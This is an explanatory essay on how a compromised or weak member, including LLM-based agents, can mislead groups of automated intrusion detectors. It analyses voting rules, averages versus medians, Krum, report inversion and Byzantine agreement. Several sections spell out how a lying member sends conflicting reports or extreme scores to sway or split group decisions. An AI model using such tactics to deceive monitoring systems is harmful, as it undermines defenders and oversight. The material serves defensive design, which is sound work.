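# How one compromised or weak member can mislead a group of automated defenders

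## Automated defenders that decide together

An intrusion detection system is a program that monitors a computer or part of a network and compares activity there with patterns that suggest an attack. Antivirus software is a familiar example. Many of these programs work alone, but others pool their judgements as a group before raising an alarm, blocking traffic or disconnecting a machine from the network. Some of these groups now consist of agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Here, a *member* is an automated defender in such a group, and the *decision rule* is the procedure that combines the members' reports into one decision.

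Automated defenders pool their judgments because several members together should make fewer mistakes than one. But a defender is software on a computer, so an attacker may take it over and use its place in the group. A member may also be bad at its job. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that interacting AI agents create threats that nobody can remove by securing each agent separately. A shared decision with one bad participant is a small and fairly tractable case of that problem.

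### Detectors that consult their peers

In *Design and Management of Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Fung and Boutaba point out that a detector working alone does poorly against new or fast-spreading attacks because it has no information about what is happening elsewhere. They propose a network in which each detector keeps a list of chosen peers, called "acquaintances", possibly from different vendors. When a detector finds something suspicious but cannot classify it with confidence, it asks its acquaintances for a diagnosis. Each replies "attack" or "no attack", and the detector combines the replies to decide whether to alert the administrator. A longer list usually gives a more accurate answer, but maintaining each acquaintance takes processing time and bandwidth, so a detector should add another only while the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra load.

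A *false alarm* treats a harmless event as an attack, and a *miss* treats an attack as harmless. Fung and Boutaba assign a loss to each error, *a* for a false alarm and *m* for a miss. If the detector puts the probability of an attack at *p* after receiving the replies, raising the alarm has an expected loss of *a*(1 − *p*), and not raising it has an expected loss of *mp*. Raising the alarm is at least as good a choice when *p* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *m*). If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, and the detector should raise the alarm on a five per cent chance of attack. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. A mistaken message to an administrator wastes a few minutes, whereas isolating a healthy computer may stop somebody's work.

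### Agents that act on what they find

The second design centers on the power to act. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents a NATO research group's work on software agents that defend military equipment. A reference architecture is a general plan that different builders can follow. The group had in mind situations such as malware already being in a vehicle's computers while the enemy jams the radio link to headquarters. No human expert can step in, so agents on board have to find and remove the malware themselves. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes AICA as "a doer, not merely a watcher" and extends the case to civilian machines such as self-driving cars, where an attack may call for a response within seconds.

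The architecture gives each agent five functions: working out the state of its surroundings, planning and selecting an action, carrying the action out, learning from experience, and collaborating and negotiating with other agents. An agent should be able to cope alone, but it turns to the others when it cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion or when its plan would affect theirs. It first discovers and authenticates its neighbours and learns what each can do. Then it sends a proposal, which another agent may accept, reject or answer with a counter-proposal. Kott and colleagues leave to later research how a set of agents gets from conflicting proposals to one decision.

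Kott and colleagues describe a scenario in which malware enters a vehicle through maintenance equipment and starts probing the internal network. The agent in the vehicle's management system detects the probing and alerts agents elsewhere on board. A second agent detects an unauthorised change to a configuration file. By the time the malware reaches the radio, the agent there has been warned of trouble in two other systems. It blocks any configuration change that lacks special privileges, so the attempt to hijack a radio channel fails. The scenario illustrates a design and is not based on an experiment, but it shows that pooling information can lead an agent to act on evidence it had not observed itself. Had the malware controlled the first agent, a false warning could have travelled by the same route. Kott and colleagues also accept that an agent may break a friendly computer by mistake,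 and they weigh that risk against the damage the enemy would do if the agent did not act.

### Language-model agents that sort alerts

Security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's systems, receive far more alerts than they can investigate. Someone has to close each alert or pass it on for deeper study, and a closed alert may get no second look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDA, a system for this first sorting. Its Strategist decides what evidence to look for and commits to a verdict. The Executor, which runs without a language model, performs the searches. An Adversary then sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge either decides or sends the case back for another round, up to a limit of three. To close an alert,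 the Judge needs positive evidence that the activity was benign or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. An empty search result is not enough by itself.

Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on 1,247 alerts from a replayed recording, 225 of which belonged to an attack. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. They also ran five simpler procedures on the same language model, and the best of these, a single-pass procedure, missed 40.4%. In another, the same agent investigated each alert three times and the majority verdict decided. This voting procedure missed 54.2%, so taking a majority of several judgements did not guarantee fewer missed attacks. However, the voting runs also searched differently from the single-pass procedure, so the gap between them may not be due to voting alone.

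AIDA's margin also needs careful interpretation because two kinds of web scanning account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. On a smaller sample of 300 alerts, giving the final decision to the Adversary instead of the Judge raised false alarms from one to nine, but removing the Adversary made no detectable difference. None of the tests included a hostile member. Tsegai and colleagues offer AIDA as support for human analysts and do not suggest that it should decide alone.

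### Four ways to pool a decision

AIDA's Judge is a central unit that combines reports. So is the detector that consults its acquaintances, at least for the one decision it has asked about. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes another alert-sorting system of this kind. Several agents follow separate lines of investigation, and one reasoning agent combines their findings. If any line calls for escalation, the whole alert counts as needing action. Wei and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Under this rule, an extra line of investigation can only add alarms, so the lower rate presumably comes from better individual checks.

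Cheah, Stone and colleagues, in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, explain why a designer might want to put one agent in charge of the others. In their simulated military convoy, low-level agents each learn one defensive action, such as blocking a source of messages or resetting the navigation module, and a higher-level agent chooses among them. If the agents had been equals, each would have received the others' information one time step late and might already have acted badly. They would also have needed to be trained together as a fixed group. But Kott and colleagues observe that a master agent is a single point of failure. A network of equals avoids this problem but makes communication more complicated.

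In a vote among peers, each member gives its own judgement and the group decides by counting them. Fung and Boutaba mention an earlier detector network, ABDIAS, that used a simple majority vote to decide about intrusions and to exclude suspicious members. They object that colluding attackers could evade the vote or even exploit it.

A group can also discuss before voting. Members read one another's answers and may revise their own, so their votes are no longer independent. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes BlockAgents, a system in which language-model agents debate for several rounds and a proposal needs a majority to pass.

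That system also has a leader, since the agents debate one member's proposal. In the purer form of leadership, one member proposes an answer and the others only vote on it. The proposal takes effect once enough members back it. The number required, called the *quorum*, is often a majority or two thirds. If the proposal fails, another leader takes a turn. Jo objects that a succession of hostile leaders can waste many rounds, and that a quorum can approve a mediocre answer even when better ones are available. In Jo's example of seven agents, a leader with a below-par answer needs only its own vote and three more. Jo proposes a leaderless alternative in which some agents answer in parallel, others score every answer, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

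### Compromised, weak and Byzantine members

A *compromised* member is controlled or steered by an attacker and may report whatever serves that attacker. It might fail to report an intrusion, so that the intrusion continues unnoticed, or raise a false alarm so that the group shuts down a healthy machine the attacker wants disabled. A *weak* member follows the procedure and reports what it concludes, but is often wrong, out of date or easily persuaded. It is still an *honest* member, because "honest" here means that a member follows the procedure, whether or not its conclusions are right.

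A compromised detector and a weak one often look the same from outside. If a detector reports "harmless" during a real intrusion, its attack patterns may be a year old, or an attacker may have told it what to answer. Fung and Boutaba have detectors send each other bogus requests to which the sender already knows the answer, and they build trust scores from the replies. They say the technique can reveal "inexperienced and/or malicious nodes", but it can't tell which kind a node is, because the tester sees only the wrong answer. Refusing to cooperate is no clearer a sign, since Kott and colleagues list ignoring another agent's warning and carrying on as a permitted response.

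Jo tries to distinguish sabotage from honest error by assuming that honest agents' poor answers stay within a known range of probability, so anything far outside that range suggests sabotage. This may catch crude sabotage, but a patient attacker can keep the compromised member's answers inside the range.

The difference between a weak member and a compromised one still matters, because a weak member errs at random while an attacker chooses which case to get wrong. A detector that randomly misses four intrusions in ten will have a worse record than a compromised one that answers correctly a hundred times and then misreports the one intrusion the attacker cares about.

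Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run across many machines, avoid having to diagnose whether a member is weak or compromised by planning for the worst case. A *Byzantine* member may behave in any way, including falling silent, working with other bad members and telling different members different things. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts as Byzantine both faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, and adversarial agents, which do not follow it. A defence that holds against one Byzantine member will also hold against one weak or compromised member.

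In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, one of the seven agents is hostile and two are merely weak, but the design has to allow for three Byzantine members. If a group is built to withstand only one bad member, a detector that nobody remembered to update may put it at that limit before any attacker arrives.

### Five detectors and an argument

Suppose five detectors have to decide together whether to isolate a computer. Each flags a real intrusion with probability 0.9 and a harmless event with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that the detectors err independently, so that once we know whether an event is an intrusion, one detector's report doesn't change the probability that another will flag it. Fung and Boutaba make the same assumption when they combine replies.

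Now let an attacker take over one of the five, or let it fall out of date. It is tempting to say that the computer is still well protected, since four good detectors outnumber one bad one. None of the works above sets out the full reasoning behind that thought, so what follows is a reconstruction. Call a group *safe* from a bad member if that member can neither turn a decision that the honest members would have got right into a wrong one nor keep the group from deciding. Then a group of automated defenders is safe from one bad member if:

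1. the decision rule gives no single member control of the outcome;
2. the honest members can settle on one decision even when a member lies to them;
3. the honest members keep their own judgement after hearing what the others report;
4. any unequal weights that the rule gives to members follow how reliable those members are at present;
5. the members do not fail together.

The premises apply differently to the four ways of pooling. A vote without discussion automatically meets the third premise, and equal votes make the fourth unnecessary. With a central unit, the members don't have to agree among themselves, so the second premise is much easier to meet, but the first fails if the central unit is itself the bad member. The AICA agents have no fixed negotiation protocol, so whether they meet the first two premises remains open. None of the four methods guarantees the fifth. When Tsegai and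 colleagues tried AIDA on a second recording, it missed only one attack alert, and the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge all agreed on that alert because they relied on the same incomplete search.

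## How much one member can move the decision under each voting rule

The first premise is that the decision rule gives no single member control of the outcome. The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link implies the opposite. A group has a *weakest link* if it does no better than its worst member. Whether a group of detectors has one depends on the decision rule, and the same group can have one for misses but not for false alarms.

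### One alarm, every alarm, or a number in between

Suppose each member reports either "alarm" or "no alarm" and a central unit counts the alarms. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists the usual rules for deciding from that count. Under an *any-one* rule, the group raises the alarm if at least one member does. Under *unanimity*, every member must report an alarm. Under *majority vote*, more than half must, so a group of five needs three alarms. All three are special cases of a rule that requires at least *k* alarms from *n* members.

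If the members err independently, a group that raises an alarm only when all members agree detects an intrusion with a probability equal to the product of its members' detection probabilities. That product can't exceed the smallest of them, so the group detects no more intrusions than its worst member does. If one detector catches only half of all intrusions, the group catches at most half, however good the others are. The rule also limits false alarms, because every member must err at once to cause one. The group therefore raises no more false alarms than the member with the fewest would raise alone.

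Under the any-one rule, the group raises an alarm whenever any member does. It therefore catches at least as many intrusions as its best member, but it also raises at least as many false alarms as the member that raises the most.

How useful one compromised member is to an attacker therefore depends on which error the attacker wants. Under the any-one rule, that member can raise a false alarm at any time. The alert-sorting system CORTEX uses this rule, so one steered line of investigation could send every alert to the analysts. If an alarm isolates a machine, the attacker can take healthy machines offline. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes a comparable motive among radios that share a frequency band and must leave it when the licensed owner transmits. A greedy radio keeps reporting that the owner is active so that the other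 radios leave the band to it. The any-one rule doesn't help an attacker who is already inside and wants to avoid detection, because any other member can still raise the alarm. That attacker would prefer a unanimity rule, which lets one silent member block every alarm.

Under a rule that needs alarms from *k* of *n* members, *k* members can force a group alarm and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. The group can therefore withstand up to *k* − 1 members that raise false alarms and *n* − *k* that miss real attacks. These two limits always add up to *n* − 1, so raising the threshold by one lets the group withstand one more member of the first kind and one fewer of the second. With equal votes, the first premise holds when *k* is at least 2 and at most *n* − 1, because no single member can then force or block an alarm. Two detectors cannot meet this condition, so the smallest group that can is three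 detectors with a majority vote.

### Five detectors under each rule

The table applies these rules to the running example's five independent detectors, each of which flags 90% of intrusions and 5% of harmless events. It shows the share of intrusions the group detects, then the share of harmless events that cause a false alarm.

| Alarms needed | Five healthy members | One votes against the truth | One votes at random |
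|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one) | 99.999% / 22.6% | 99.99% / 100% | 99.995% / 59.3% |
| 2 | 99.95% / 2.3% | 99.6% / 18.5% | 99.8% / 10.0% |
| 3 (majority) | 99.1% / 0.12% | 94.8% / 1.4% | 97.2% / 0.73% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 0.003% | 65.6% / 0.05% | 80.2% / 0.02% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 59.0% / under 0.001% | 0% / under 0.001% | 32.8% / under 0.001% |

The majority figures are the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five members flag the same event. With five healthy members, the probability that a majority flags an intrusion is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 0.991. If one member always votes against the truth, it won't flag the intrusion, so at least three of the other four must. The probability of that is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴, or 0.948. On a harmless event, the compromised member votes "alarm", so only two of the others need to make the same mistake for the group to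 raise a false alarm.

A majority vote of five detectors, with one member reporting falsely, still misses fewer intrusions and raises fewer false alarms than one healthy detector working alone, so the group is not as weak as its weakest member. But the false reports increase missed intrusions from 0.86% to 5.2%, about six times as many, and false alarms twelvefold. On a network with 10,000 harmless events a day, that means about 140 false alarms instead of 12.

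All of this damage occurs when the other four members split two against two, the only case in which one vote changes the result. Economists call the fifth voter *pivotal* in that case. The four healthy members split evenly on 4.9% of intrusions and 1.4% of harmless events. When at least three of them agree, the liar cannot change the result, so a majority vote of five is safe from one bad member in the sense defined earlier.

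A compromised vote matters most when the healthy detectors are unsure, however, and an attacker can choose an intrusion that produces more ties among them. If the intrusion is disguised so well that each healthy detector flags it only half the time, the four healthy detectors split evenly in 37.5% of cases, and the liar cuts the group's detection rate from 50% to 31%.

The table assumes that the lying detector has inside information about whether each event is an intrusion. A compromised detector without that information can do almost as much harm by reporting the opposite of its own finding, because that finding is usually right. The group then detects 95.3% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 1.3% of harmless events.

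With one member voting at random, the group's figures, 97.2% and 0.73%, are exactly those of a majority vote among three healthy detectors. The random vote matters only when the four healthy members split two to two, and then each side is equally likely to win. Discarding one of the four healthy votes at random has the same effect. It doesn't change the majority in a four to none or three to one split, and in a two to two split each side is equally likely to lose a vote and therefore the decision. A member that guesses thus adds no information and leaves the group with the equivalent of three honest votes instead of four.

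Most weak members still do better than a coin flip. If one of five detectors is out of date and misses four intrusions in ten, but raises no more false alarms than the others, the majority detects 97.7% of intrusions, compared with 99.1% when all five are healthy. Its false-alarm rate does not change. One neglected member is therefore a modest problem under majority vote, but the problem is more serious when all the peers are weak. In *A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Zhu, Fung and colleagues (2010) simulated a detector that consults its peers one after another until it can expect to detect at least 95% of intrusions with at most 10% false alarms. It needed about three peers when their expertise was 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about fifty when it was 0.2. Zhu and colleagues left malicious insiders to future work, so these results don't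 show how many peers would be needed to compensate for one that lies.

Adding members helps against a single compromised member if the members' errors are independent. With eleven detectors of the same quality, one of which always votes against the truth, a majority still detects 99.8% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 0.006% of harmless events, which is better than five healthy detectors achieve. The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. His theorem, as stated in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), is that a simple majority of independent voters, each a little more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee this when members tend to fail together.

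The best threshold depends partly on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that one event in twenty is an intrusion and that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The two error rates then carry equal weight and can be added. In a group of five, a majority threshold gives the lowest sum, about 1% with healthy members and 6.6% with a liar. If a miss is 190 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of two alarms is better, with or without the liar. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of ten detectors. One test compared the average of the reports with a fixed threshold of 0.5, which amounts to a majority vote. Its penalty for errors rose steadily as they gave misses more weight. The penalty rose more slowly for a test that took the weight of each error into account.

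### Members that vote with the outcome in mind

These calculations assume that an honest member reports what it found. Game theorists have also studied jurors who instead vote in whatever way produces the best verdict. If conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who has doubts may therefore conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence, and vote to convict as well. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts how Feddersen and Pesendorfer used this reasoning in 1998 to show that requiring unanimity in a large jury can make it more likely that an innocent defendant is convicted.

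A program that matches traffic against stored attack patterns does not reason this way, but an agent trained on the group's results might learn to act as if it did. Under unanimity, its vote changes the outcome only when every other member has raised the alarm, so training could push it towards agreeing. A rule meant to prevent false alarms would then produce more of them. This is an extrapolation from juries and may not hold for real detectors. Even for juries, the result does not show that unanimity is always a bad rule. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that the lowest of the members' signals determines the outcome under unanimity, so how well the rule works depends on how much those low signals reveal.

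### Averages, medians and the breakdown point

Many detectors can report more than "alarm" or "no alarm". Suppose five of them give the probability of an attack as 0.82, 0.85, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, and the group raises the alarm if the average is at least 0.7. The average is 0.862, so the group raises the alarm. If an attacker takes over the member that reported 0.86 and makes it report 0, the average falls to 0.69 and the group does not raise the alarm, even though the four honest members all reported probabilities above 0.8.

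The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, falls only from 0.86 to 0.85. If the compromised member had reported 1 instead, the median would have been 0.88. Whatever this member reports, the median stays between 0.85 and 0.88.

Statisticians measure this difference by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of members whose reports, if corrupted, can push the group's result arbitrarily far. For an average of *n* unrestricted numbers it is 1/*n*, because one member can drag the average anywhere by reporting a large enough number. For the median of five numbers it is three fifths, and it approaches one half as the group grows. This is because the median always lies between two values from honest members as long as fewer than half the members are bad, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*.

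Blanchard and colleagues were interested in machine learning spread over many computers. Each "worker" computer proposes a change to the model, in the form of a long list of numbers, and a central server combines the proposals, usually by averaging them. They proved that no rule of this type tolerates even one Byzantine worker. The proof takes one line. Let the server compute λ₁*V*₁ + … + λₙ*V*ₙ, where the *V*s are the proposals and the λs are fixed weights, none of them zero. Let *U* be any result the attacker would like. If the last worker is Byzantine, it proposes

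*V*ₙ = (*U* − λ₁*V*₁ − … − λₙ₋₁*V*ₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the sum cancels every term except *U*. This works for any choice of weights in which the compromised worker's weight isn't zero, and the designer can't deliberately set that weight to zero without knowing which worker is compromised.

To make the result exactly *U*, the attacker has to know the other proposals, as Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. An attacker without that knowledge can still badly distort an average by sending an extremely large proposal. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also notes that one Byzantine failure can completely skew the average of the workers' proposals.

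Groups of defenders usually have a protection that these workers lack, because they report probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. To bring the average of the five scores down to 0.3, the compromised member would have to report −1.95, which the central unit can reject as invalid. With bounded scores, one member can move an equal-weight average by at most 1/*n*, which is 0.2 in a group of five and 0.02 in a group of fifty. In the example, it can put the average anywhere from 0.69 to 0.89. It can control the decision only because the threshold of 0.7 lies in that range, and it can stop the alarm only by reporting a score below 0.05. If the threshold were 0.6, no valid score would stop the alarm. The first premise therefore still fails for an average of bounded scores, but only in close cases. Unequal weights would widen the range for the member with the largest weight.

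Votes are the extreme case of bounded reports, because each one can only be 0 or 1. Honest members with scores of 0.86 and 0.99 each count as one alarm, and a liar can't count for more than that. This is why one liar did so much less harm to the count of five votes than to the average of five scores. With an odd number of votes, taking the median gives the same result as a majority vote, and so does averaging with a threshold of one half. However, voting discards the detail in the scores. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* collects results in which sensor networks detect better when they combine detailed scores than when they count votes, though detailed scores need more communication.

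The median limits the influence of a single correct detector as much as that of a compromised one. Suppose only one of five detectors has the pattern for a new attack and reports 0.95, while the others report 0.2 or less. The median is at most 0.2, so the group raises no alarm.

The median works on single numbers, but some reports contain several. For these, the group can select the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one Byzantine member but not two, because one can shift the average with an extreme report while the other reports the shifted average. The attack works even when scores are bounded. Suppose three honest members report 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90, one attacker reports 0, and a second reports 0.6425, which is exactly the average of all five. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances,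 so the group selects 0.6425 instead of the median, 0.82, and raises no alarm.

Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant reports. To withstand *f* bad members out of *n*, Krum scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the report with the lowest score. In the earlier example with one false report of 0, Krum compares each report with its two nearest neighbours and selects 0.88. The mathematical guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so a group needs at least five members to withstand one bad one. It also requires the honest reports to agree closely, which is reasonable for workers that estimate the same quantity but less reasonable for detectors that watch different parts of a network.

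### When half the reports are inverted

A better voting rule can't help a group that is receiving no information. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) worked out when this happens to a central unit. In their model, many identical sensors each send the unit one bit, "signal" or "no signal". An attacker controls a known fraction of the sensors, but the unit can't identify which ones. The compromised sensors have only their own readings, not the true answer, and do the most damage by reporting the opposite of what they read.

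Let *d* be the probability that a healthy sensor reports an alarm during an intrusion, *f* the probability that it does so for a harmless event, and α the probability that a given sensor belongs to the attacker. The central unit then receives an alarm from that sensor with probability (1 − α)*d* + α(1 − *d*) during an intrusion and (1 − α)*f* + α(1 − *f*) for a harmless event. These probabilities differ by (1 − 2α)(*d* − *f*). The central unit depends entirely on this difference, because a report is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely in one situation than in the other.

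In the running example, a healthy sensor raises an alarm for 90% of intrusions and 5% of harmless events, so an alarm is a good sign of trouble. If the attacker controls each sensor with probability one fifth, the figures become 74% and 23%. At two fifths, they are 58% and 41%. At one half, both are 50%, so an alarm is equally likely whether or not there is an intrusion. Even combining the reports doesn't help, and the central unit can do no better than go by how common intrusions are in general.

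If an attacker controlling more than half the sensors inverted all its reports, the unit could recover by reading every report backwards. Kailkhura and colleagues show that the attacker can prevent this by inverting just enough of its reports that any report the unit receives is equally likely to be inverted or not. With four fifths of the sensors, for example, it would invert each of its reports with probability 0.625.

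The result is exact only if the attacker's control of each sensor is determined independently at random. If the unit instead knows that exactly one of two detectors inverts its findings, it will receive exactly one alarm in 82% of intrusions and 90.5% of harmless events. This difference provides a little information, but hardly enough to act on. A unit that keeps records may also learn over time which sensors to distrust, which the model does not account for.

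For a single bad member, the limit matters mainly in very small groups, since one member of a pair is already half the group. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* cites an earlier finding that even one Byzantine sensor can make the combination fail under certain assumptions. Under the any-one rule or unanimity, this can happen in a group of any size. A large group can fix the problem by changing its rule, but no rule helps a group whose reports are no better than coin tosses.

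### Why an owner may neglect a member

Economists have studied why somebody would let a member of a group become weak. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers a system whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people, each of whom bears the cost of their own effort. Building on a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, he distinguishes three cases: reliability may depend on the sum of the efforts, on the smallest effort (*weakest link*) or on the largest (*best shot*). He illustrates the last two with a city's defences, which depend on the lowest point of the wall if there is one wall of uneven height, and on the highest wall if there are several.

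In the weakest-link case, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system. In an example with invented numbers, two owners each run a detector, and the system works with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the smaller of their efforts. A unit of effort costs each of them 1, and a failure costs Anna 10 and Ben 2. Each owner adds effort until one more unit would cost more than it saves, so Anna would stop at a reliability of 90% and Ben at 50%. Since anything beyond Ben's effort is wasted, Anna stops at 50% too. If they chose together, counting both losses and both costs, they would settle on 83%. Ben need not be careless or malicious to stop at 50%, because most of the loss from his neglect falls on Anna and he has no reason to take it into account.

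People free ride less in weakest-link systems than in systems where efforts add up or the best effort decides, because in those one person can rely on another. Varian shows that if all members have the same costs and benefits, a weakest-link system reaches the effort that is best for the group, however many members there are, because everyone knows that their own effort could be the one that counts. There are other equilibria in which everyone does less because everyone else does, but Varian treats the best one as the likely outcome. Anna and Ben's problem comes from their unequal stakes.

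Under an any-one rule, one member's detection is enough to protect the group. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses two players in this position, who each choose how likely their own protective measure is to succeed. Each values protection at *V* and spends *cx*²/2 to reach a probability of *x*. If each plans for the worst case, in which the other provides no help, both choose *V*/*c*. If each counts on the other, both choose a lower probability, *V*/(*V* + *c*). With *V* at 1 and *c* at 2, the probability of protection falls from 75% to 56%. Both players end up worse off, even after subtracting what they saved.

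An attacker who looks for the easiest member makes a weakest-link system even harder to defend. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes a contest in which the defender must hold all of several weak points and the attacker needs only one. In equilibrium, the defender spreads its resources evenly and the attacker puts everything into one point chosen at random. The defender does as well as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of weak points. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds half the time with one point to defend and a tenth of the time with five. This model fits a group in which capturing one member is enough for the attacker's goal, such as forcing alarms when any one member can raise them. Each new member then gives the attacker another target. Under majority vote, an attacker who wants full control of a five-detector group's decision has to capture three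 detectors.

Majority vote fits none of Varian's three cases exactly. It best protects the group from a bad member, but it also gives each owner little reason to maintain or improve a detector, because one member's quality matters only when the others are tied. If one of the five healthy detectors goes from catching 90% of intrusions to catching 95%, a majority of the five catches only 0.24 percentage points more. The same improvement would add 3.3 points under unanimity and 5 points for a detector working alone.

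Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, found the same tension in juries. Each juror in a larger jury has less reason to pay attention, so a larger jury may decide less accurately, contrary to Condorcet's theorem. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, reply that this result depends on all jurors becoming equally less attentive. If some pay attention and the rest don't, accuracy rises to a maximum at a certain jury size and then levels off. This outcome seems at least as plausible for detectors, since a few well-funded owners might keep their detectors up to date while everyone else relies on them. But then most of the votes come from weak members, and majority voting gives every vote equal weight.

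How far this applies depends on who owns the members, because the people who update the software weigh effort against reward. If one security team runs all five detectors, it bears the whole loss and has no one to free-ride on, although it may still run short of time. A network of detectors from different organisations is closer to Varian's model, and in one respect worse. When a detector asks its acquaintances for a diagnosis, a wrong answer harms the one that asked, while the owner of the one that answered may lose nothing. That owner still makes some effort, mostly because the same updates protect its own machines, and perhaps because it wants good answers in return.

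Varian also proposes a legal rule to correct the problem in the weakest-link case. The rule sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it pays the others' losses after a failure. Simply making people pay whenever the system fails is not enough. A detector network could adopt a similar rule, for instance that no member's attack patterns may be more than a week old. This would give Ben a reason to match Anna, but it would do nothing about a compromised member, whose patterns may be up to date.

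## Reaching agreement when a member may lie

The second premise is that the honest members can agree on one decision even when a member lies to them. This was assumed in the previous section's vote counts, because a central unit received one report from each member and announced a single result. Without a central unit, the members have to count the votes themselves. In the running example, each of the five detectors would send its vote to the other four, count all five votes and act on the majority.

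One lying member can defeat a majority vote among five detectors. Suppose two honest detectors see an intrusion and two do not. The fifth tells the first pair "alarm" and the second pair "no alarm". The first pair counts three alarms and blocks the suspect machine, while the second pair counts two and lets its traffic through. If each detector guards a different gateway, the malware still has two ways out, and the detectors record different decisions for the group.

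### One liar among three, and among four

The standard account of this problem grew out of a NASA-sponsored project to build computers that keep working when some parts fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an imaginary Byzantine army whose divisions are camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger and must all adopt the same plan, but some may be traitors.

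The problem reduces to a smaller one, in which one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent. Among detectors, the order corresponds to one member's report. The honest members must all record the same report for that member, and if the member is honest, they must record the report it sent.

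Three members cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose detector A sends its report to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B has received "attack" from A, but C tells B that A said "harmless". Either C is lying about an honest A, or A is lying and sent them different reports. In the first case, B must record "attack", because honest members must record an honest member's report correctly. B cannot tell the cases apart, so it must record "attack" in the second case too. But in the second case C is also honest, and it has received "harmless" from A and hears "attack" from B. By the same reasoning, C must record "harmless", so two honest members hold different records. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar in one case can send whatever the honest member would have sent in the other.

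Four members can reach agreement by a simple procedure even if one of them lies. A sends its report to B, C and D, each of them passes what it received to the other two, and each records the majority of the three versions it then holds. If A is honest and D lies, B has the true report twice, once from A and once through C, so its majority is correct whatever D sends. If A is the liar, it can send "attack" to some and "harmless" to others, but B, C and D are then all honest, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same majority. They treat a missing report as "harmless", so they still agree if A sends nothing to some of them.

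In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* Byzantine ones. If six members could cope with two liars, then three computers could cope with one bad computer by each running the programs of two of the six members, which the argument above rules out. The same reasoning shows that 3*f* members are too few for any *f*. Lamport and colleagues gave a method that works whenever more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. It repeats the passing-on step once for each liar it has to withstand.

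To vote, the group runs the procedure once for each member's report. Every honest member then has the same list of reports and can apply the same voting rule to it. Five detectors can do this if one of them lies, but they need 80 messages for each decision, whereas a central unit would need five reports. The number of messages rises steeply with the number of liars the group allows for, and seven members that allow for two need 1,092.

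### Signatures and overlapping quorums

The three-member argument depends on C being able to misquote A. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, prevents this. If A signs "attack", C cannot show B a "harmless" signed by A. If A sends B and C different signed reports, they exchange them, find the contradiction and apply an agreed default. Three members can therefore cope with one liar. More generally, signatures let honest members agree on a sender's report however many of the others lie.

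A signature proves only which key signed a message. An attacker who takes over a detector usually gets its key too, so the compromised detector can still sign false reports, but it cannot forge messages from other members. A voting group still needs an honest majority, because a lying majority can outvote the honest members without forging anything.

Many practical systems rely on quorums instead of collecting every version of every message. For example, a group of four members, one of which may be Byzantine, can require three members to back a decision before it takes effect. Any two groups of three then share at least two members, as A, B and C share B and C with B, C and D. At least one of the shared members is honest and backs only one decision, so two conflicting decisions cannot both reach a quorum. If the Byzantine member does not vote, the three honest members can still form a quorum.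 Both properties also hold for a quorum of 2*f* + 1 in a group of 3*f* + 1 members, up to *f* of which may be Byzantine.

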